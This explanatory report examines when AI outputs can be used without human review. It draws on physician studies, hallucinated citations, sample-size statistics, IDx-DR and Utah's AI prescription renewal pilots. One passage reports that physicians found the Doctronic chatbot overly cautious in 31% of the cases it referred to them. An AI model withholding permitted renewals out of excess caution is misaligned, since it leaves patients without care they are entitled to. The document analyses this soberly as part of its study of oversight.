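Overall, physicians who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%. That is close to the 70% in the lease example, but it leaves out physicians who didn't start with the right answer. Including them would probably lower the catch rate.

The assistant was also more accurate than its reviewers. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 87.5% of the 192 questions rated by three physicians, so accepting all its answers would probably have beaten the physicians' 82.6%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar pattern in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Physicians with an LLM scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the LLM alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. These were written cases and exam questions, which leave out most of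 what a doctor does, but the results show that reviewers can make accuracy worse by overruling a strong model when it is right.

### Errors that got past professionals

Outside experiments, most of the errors that come to light are references to things that don't exist, which are the easiest errors to prove. Charlotin had counted 1,598 court cases involving false material by June 2026, and many of the people who filed it were lawyers with a professional duty to check it.

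Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, that the consulting firm's report was full of AI hallucinations. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after people found AI-generated references that nobody could verify, according to Malinga (2026) in *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations*. Someone presumably read each of these documents before publication, but may not have looked up the references.

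The largest study of such errors covers scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed references that weren't to academic work, and looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore took the unmatched rate from before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. These are their estimates for August 2025:

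| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published medical and biological papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers contained only a few hallucinated references among many real ones, so the problem isn't confined to a small number of wholly fabricated papers. But small teams and authors with few earlier publications had higher rates.

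Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals. Peer review and editing left 85.3% of the hallucinated references in place. The real catch rate may be somewhat higher than 14.7%, because some unmatched references could be genuine works missing from the databases, which editors would rightly keep. Peer reviewers also concentrate on methods and conclusions, and journals rarely ask them to look up every title. Still, a quick search can reveal an invented title, so the low catch rate suggests that hardly anyone searched.

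### What the counts can't show

A count of cases can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and 1% contain an invented case that nobody caught before filing. The next year they file 400,000, and the share falls to 0.5%. The number of bad filings doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, even though each filing is half as likely to be bad. Charlotin's total can also rise because judges and opposing lawyers check more citations. It can't include falsehoods that nobody has noticed.

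The total also depends on which cases are included. Malinga reports that Willy Seyama, a South African entrepreneur, told a conference in Johannesburg that he had identified 59 high-profile cases worldwide, a tiny fraction of Charlotin's figure. Seyama is developing a product that checks AI-written text, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

The citation study measures invented references as a share of all references in published papers, so it can't show what share of the invented ones authors catch before publication. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. The rates in published papers are far lower, partly because people chose most of the references themselves and partly because authors removed some of the invented ones, though nobody knows how many. The overall rate could rise while models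 improve, if enough additional authors start using them. The data stop in August 2025, so they can't show whether the newest models, which rarely invent references, have reversed the trend.

### Ways to catch more

Checking an answer against its source works well when the source plainly doesn't support it. The physicians in Chanda's study resisted 92% of wrong answers in that situation. The check works badly when the model cites a passage that seems to fit, so a reviewer should also read the rest of the lease and any amendments. The BCG researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat. Invented references are easier to catch because software can look up every one before anybody reads the document.

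In a blind second opinion, the reviewer works out an answer before seeing the model's. If the lawyer writes "60 days" and the summary gives 30, the disagreement is obvious, and neither answer has influenced the other. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion in diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements beat conventional resources, but that working together wasn't clearly better than using the AI alone. This supports using a second opinion but doesn't show that the order matters. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, yet they gave up 17 of 48 right answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI. Sending disagreements to a third person would probably be safer than letting the reviewer switch. However, a fully blind opinion takes as long as doing the work without AI.

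Seeded errors are mistakes that a firm deliberately adds to some outputs to see whether its reviewers find them. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. If the same reviewer also found 14 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about six remain. This method works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The firm must also remove all the seeded errors before anyone uses the documents.

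The physician trial in Pakistan and the cognitive surrender experiments both used planted errors, so the method can clearly measure how well people check. There is less evidence that it improves checking in everyday work. Immediate feedback combined with payment helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which is encouraging because a firm can give reviewers the same kind of feedback by planting errors. But it is unclear whether the feedback or the payment helped. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert but could make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in ordinary work.

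More time may help reviewers find the right answer, but it may not make them more suspicious of the AI's. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one when time was limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found something similar among pathology experts estimating whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further off under time pressure.

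### Indispensable, or a formality?

The case for keeping human review is that someone must be able to stop a false statement before it does harm. A citation lookup can also stop an invented case, so a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, goes slightly too far when it calls review of each output the only kind of control that directly addresses accuracy in time. But software can't yet reliably tell whether a real case supports an argument, and the court will hold the lawyer responsible either way. Even the imperfect reviewer in the lease example stops 140 errors that would otherwise reach clients.

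The same commentary also makes the opposing case, that review is often inadequate in practice. There may be too much material to review, and reviewers may be too expensive. Tired lawyers also tend to accept material that supports the argument they already want to make. A firm that buys the product for its speed may leave no time for checking. If a reviewer catches only 10% of errors, 180 of the 200 get through, and each now has a lawyer's approval. Clients and colleagues may then trust a wrong summary more than if no one had checked it.

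These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what review can do and the second is about what many organisations do. A lawyer who reads each lease and a lawyer who approves 200 summaries in a morning can both comply with a policy that "a qualified person reviews every output". The policy is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the firm has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch.

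The firm would also need to know how accurate its work was before it bought the model. Mondaq's commentator points out that nobody has good figures for how often lawyers misread cases, or doctors misread test results, without AI. Suppose a lawyer checks every summary the model writes and 0.6% are still wrong. That is an improvement if the firm's lawyers got 3% wrong when they wrote summaries by hand, but it is six times as many errors if they got 0.1% wrong.

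## What evidence would justify using outputs that nobody has reviewed?

Suppose a firm's lawyers got 3% of lease summaries wrong when they wrote them by hand, and its model gets 2% wrong without review. The firm could drop the review and still make fewer mistakes than it used to. But it would first need good evidence that the 2% figure is accurate and will hold for next year's leases. It would also need to know how much harm the mistakes cause.

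### Does trust require reasoning?

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she wants a model to get the right answer "for the right reason" so that people can trust it even in fields where no program can check the result. Tal Linzen's standard is the reliable use of an algorithm, which a pocket calculator meets.

The opposing case rests on AlphaFold, which is also Mitchell's example. Biologists rely on its unexplained predictions of protein structures because they have compared well with experiments. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Sébastien Bubeck takes this side for LLMs and thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it.

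Good test results are enough to justify using unreviewed outputs in cases like those tested. If a model has summarised thousands of ordinary leases with very few mistakes, it will probably get the next ordinary lease right, however it does so. How the model reaches its answers matters when conditions differ from those in the test. Suppose two models each misstate 0.5% of notice periods. One reads the clause and applies the current statute, which the software supplies. The other has learned that leases of this type nearly always require 30 days. If the legislature then raises the minimum to 60 days, the first model will adapt, but the second will keep answering 30. Nobody could have told the two models apart from their scores before the change.

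So it would be very useful to know how a model reaches its answers, but researchers can trace only selected computations in a few models, and a model's own explanation may describe a method it didn't use. The firm therefore has to rely on testing, and have a person read any lease unlike the ones in its tests. Researchers who use AlphaFold do something similar. The program gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and they treat the low-scoring parts with caution.

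### What to establish before dropping review

A firm could build its case in roughly this order:

1. Define the task and the error. "Summarise leases" is too vague to test. "State the rent, the notice period and every right to end the lease early" is much better. The firm should also decide in advance whether leaving something out counts as a mistake.
2. Sample from real use. The test cases should be a random draw from the leases that clients send, including bad scans and handwritten amendments. A vendor's tidy examples measure something else.
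3. Grade independently. The graders should work out each answer from the lease before they see the model's, and shouldn't work for the vendor. If two graders disagree on 1% of leases, the test can't establish an error rate of 0.1% until someone resolves those disagreements.
4. Fix the version. This covers the prompt, the search software and the settings as well as the model. A vendor that quietly replaces any of them has replaced the thing the firm tested.
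5. Report results by subgroup. Each type of lease needs enough cases of its own. Where outputs affect people, such as applicants for a tenancy, the firm also needs paired tests for bias.
6. Compare with the present human process. The same graders should mark summaries by lawyers and by the model without knowing which is which.
7. Run a prospective trial. The firm sets a pass mark, then runs the model on new leases as they arrive, with people still checking before anyone acts. This can reveal problems that a file of old leases can't, such as staff uploading the wrong document.
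8. Retest after every update. Some random checks should continue between updates too, because the leases can change even if the model doesn't.

None of this evidence shows how the model works. Subgroup results and repeated testing partly make up for that, because they show where accuracy drops and may show when.

### How many clean cases are enough?

If a model's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

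(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, finding no errors in 3,000 independent cases supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is under 1 in 1,000. Finding none in 300,000 supports a rate under 1 in 100,000, which is what Pieces Technologies advertised. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%.

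A single error makes the test considerably longer. These are the approximate numbers of cases needed to support "under 1 in 1,000":

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The firm has to choose n beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

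The weak point is the assumption that errors on different leases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 leases come from 30 landlords who each use one template for 100 leases. If the model misreads a template's notice clause, it will probably misread it in all 100. In the worst case, the firm has effectively tested 30 cases, not 3,000, and the rule supports only an error rate of "under 1 in 10".

Real cases usually fall somewhere between. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m at 100 and ρ at only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 leases then count as about 275 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. This is only an approximation when errors are so rare, but it shows that even a slight resemblance within groups can raise the limit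 substantially.

Shared causes also make errors occur in clusters. Thirty lawyers are unlikely to misread the same clause in the same week, but one model can misread it in every lease it handles after an update. An average of 1 error in 1,000 might therefore mean several years without errors and then hundreds of wrong summaries before anyone notices, so a clean record is weak evidence that this won't happen.

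### When is a review worth its cost?

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on what an error costs. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the average loss from an error and r the cost of one review. Reviewing one output prevents an average loss of e × c × L, so on cost alone the firm should skip review when

e × c × L < r

If 0.5% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $10,000, reviewing an output is worth up to 0.005 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $35. If each missed error costs $500, a review is worth up to $1.75. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to review an output, at a cost to the firm of $25, the firm should review the outputs with $10,000 at stake and use the $500 ones without review.

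Reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs, which lowers the value of reviewing. If they did so in 0.1% of cases, and each error cost the same $10,000, the value of a review would fall from $35 to about $25, barely more than the review costs.

The firm doesn't know e exactly, so it should use the upper limit from its test. Replacing e with 3/n and rearranging gives the number of clean cases it needs before it can skip review:

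n > 3 × c × L / r

If a mistake costs $10,000 and a review costs $25, a firm needs 840 cases as evidence. If a mistake costs $1 million, it needs 84,000. A firm can reasonably collect the evidence for cheap mistakes, but it may never see enough cases for very expensive ones, and paying the reviewer is then simpler.

The rule allows different policies for different outputs. A firm could send a lawyer only the leases with the most money at stake, or those where the model abstains. It should also keep reviewing a random sample, because otherwise it will stop learning what e is.

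In some situations the rule gives bad advice:

- The average loss can be misleading. If 99 errors cost $100 each and one costs $1 million, the average is about $10,100, but a firm that has seen only a few errors will probably put it at $100.
- Some harm is irreversible. Money can compensate a client for a late notice, but it can't undo a death or a wrongful deportation, and putting a price on these so that they fit into L doesn't make them acceptable.
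- The firm may save the $25 while someone else bears the loss. A landlord's software might be cheap for the landlord and cost a tenant their home.
- People may have a right to a hearing, a reason or a human decision. A low error rate doesn't satisfy such a right, just as a court can't skip a trial because the police are usually correct.

Waiting for a reviewer can also do harm, as when a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while a renewal sits in a doctor's queue. The formula leaves out this harm unless r includes the delay.

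### An eye test without a doctor

The United States already allows some automated medical decisions that no doctor reviews. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR, which is not an LLM, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

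The evidence came from a prospective trial with 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, the company froze the software and set pass marks. The software had to detect more than 85% of people with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the others. A separate centre graded more detailed images without seeing the software's answers. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

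The screening system missed 25 people with diabetic eye disease, and about 4% of those it cleared had the disease. The FDA didn't require near-zero errors, which makes sense given the consequences of a mistake. The disease usually develops slowly and the patient is due another test in a year, while a false alarm leads to a specialist's examination. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so the realistic alternative is often no test at all.

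This meets most of the requirements on the list, although the trial measured accuracy and not whether patients kept their sight. The task makes the requirements much easier to meet, because there are only two main answers and experts can use better images to establish which is right. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no comparable list of possible mistakes to test.

### Utah's prescription renewals

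A pilot in Utah comes closer to the systems this report is about. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label, and the software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

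The agreement removes human review in stages, and Utah has since used the same design for other companies. Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels.

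| Company | Physician checks before the prescription goes out | Physician checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% each month |

Legion's AI and physicians must agree in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement also includes a benchmark for how often the AI and physicians agree, but it sets no minimum.

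Even Legion's pass marks allow more errors than they seem to. Four disagreements in 250 cases would pass, although the true disagreement rate could be about 3.6%. Nine in 1,000 would also pass, although the true rate could be about 1.6%.

For Doctronic, 250 patients is a small sample because the original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. If patients asked for each drug equally often, the five that prevent blood clots would account for six or seven of the 250. Even seven cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of one in three. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a much stronger test, with 250 reviewed prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement mentions only the first 250 patients.

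Doctronic also offered the state an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug, so the 99.2% is a poor guide to how well the AI would handle renewals.

### What the first results show

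Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of them approved 97% of the recommendations. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first physician questioned about 65 of those, and neither physician approved about 22.

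The 97% figure is probably too high. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If the AI and the first physician both overlooked a dangerous interaction, nobody checked the case again. A fairer check would also send a second physician some of the cases on which the AI and the first physician agreed. The sample was small, and the reviewers work for Doctronic. Their agreement may also partly reflect automation bias if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion.

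However, 91% may be close to the highest agreement rate possible without reviewers deferring to the AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that also holds for Legion's psychiatric renewals, a pass mark of 98% would be hard to reach without such deference, though those cases may be more clear-cut. Either way, agreement with one doctor is weak evidence that a renewal was safe.

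Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it passed to them instead of recommending a renewal. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but results from before the change wouldn't show how the system performs after it. The agreement allows regular updates and doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of 250 after each one.

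The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic analysed the disagreements itself and rated them as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses that random samples of honest patients would probably miss. A low average error rate offers little protection against someone trying to obtain a drug, because that person will look for the one request in 10,000 that gets past the checks.

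Doctors' organisations objected anyway. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The state had already refused to suspend the pilot, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This argument was a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot.

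The best argument for the pilot is the weakness of the alternative. Most of Utah has too few primary care doctors, and Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) therefore compares the AI's access to medical records with what clinicians usually have in front of them when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, but it needs an error rate for ordinary renewals, which the five-month results don't include.

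In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. So after nine months, the pilot had produced evidence only about reviewed renewals. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and, as HealthDay reports, dropped two drugs from the list. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic plans to check only 10% of cases in the second stage. Unless the state has amended the agreement, that would breach it, because it requires a physician to review every case.

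### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can use an AI's proof without reading it if Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepts it. Because Lean checks every proof, they don't need to rely on an error rate measured on a sample. A model could be wrong 99% of the time and still be safe to use, as long as people use only the proofs that Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at Erdős problems wasted money, but they didn't result in a false theorem being accepted as proved.

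People have good reason to trust the checker. Its kernel, a fairly small core program, checks each step against fixed logical rules, and other programmers have written separate versions to test it against. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote the proof.

A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A model could therefore "prove" that one quantity is never smaller than another by proving that the first minus the second is at least 0, which is true of any two natural numbers. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but the proof would not show how the two quantities compare. For the unit distance problem, someone would need to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, which is far less work than reading 1.2 million lines.

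Few other tasks allow this. Mitchell and Kambhampati both told Quanta Magazine that current systems work partly because ordinary software guides and checks the model's output. A firm can do some of this checking, using a program to confirm that a date in a summary appears in the lease or that a cited case exists. But no program can compare an ambiguous clause with what the landlord and tenant intended, so the firm still has to check that part of the summary by sampling.

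### Where the law still requires a person

Even with good evidence, a company may not be legally allowed to drop review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A company that copied Doctronic in a state without such a waiver could be breaking the law, no matter how accurate its system was.

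The waivers are also narrow. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three newer pilots in which the state agreed not to enforce particular telehealth and professional licensing laws. According to HealthDay, two of those companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight. The state has in effect stopped requiring review of Doctronic's renewals by agreeing not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, but patients who are harmed keep every legal remedy against the company.

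Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Having an employee approve the output without reviewing it may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

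The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, to make it possible for people to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. These duties had not yet begun to apply in late 2026. They require that people be able to oversee a system, which doesn't necessarily mean reading each output.

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A vendor's low error rate doesn't remove that duty. Work that doesn't go to court leaves more room for judgement. In its 2024 Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association advised that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have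 to check the whole collection by hand if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large that smaller set should be. If the tool summarised 300 independent contracts without an error, the rule of three would support an error rate under 1%.
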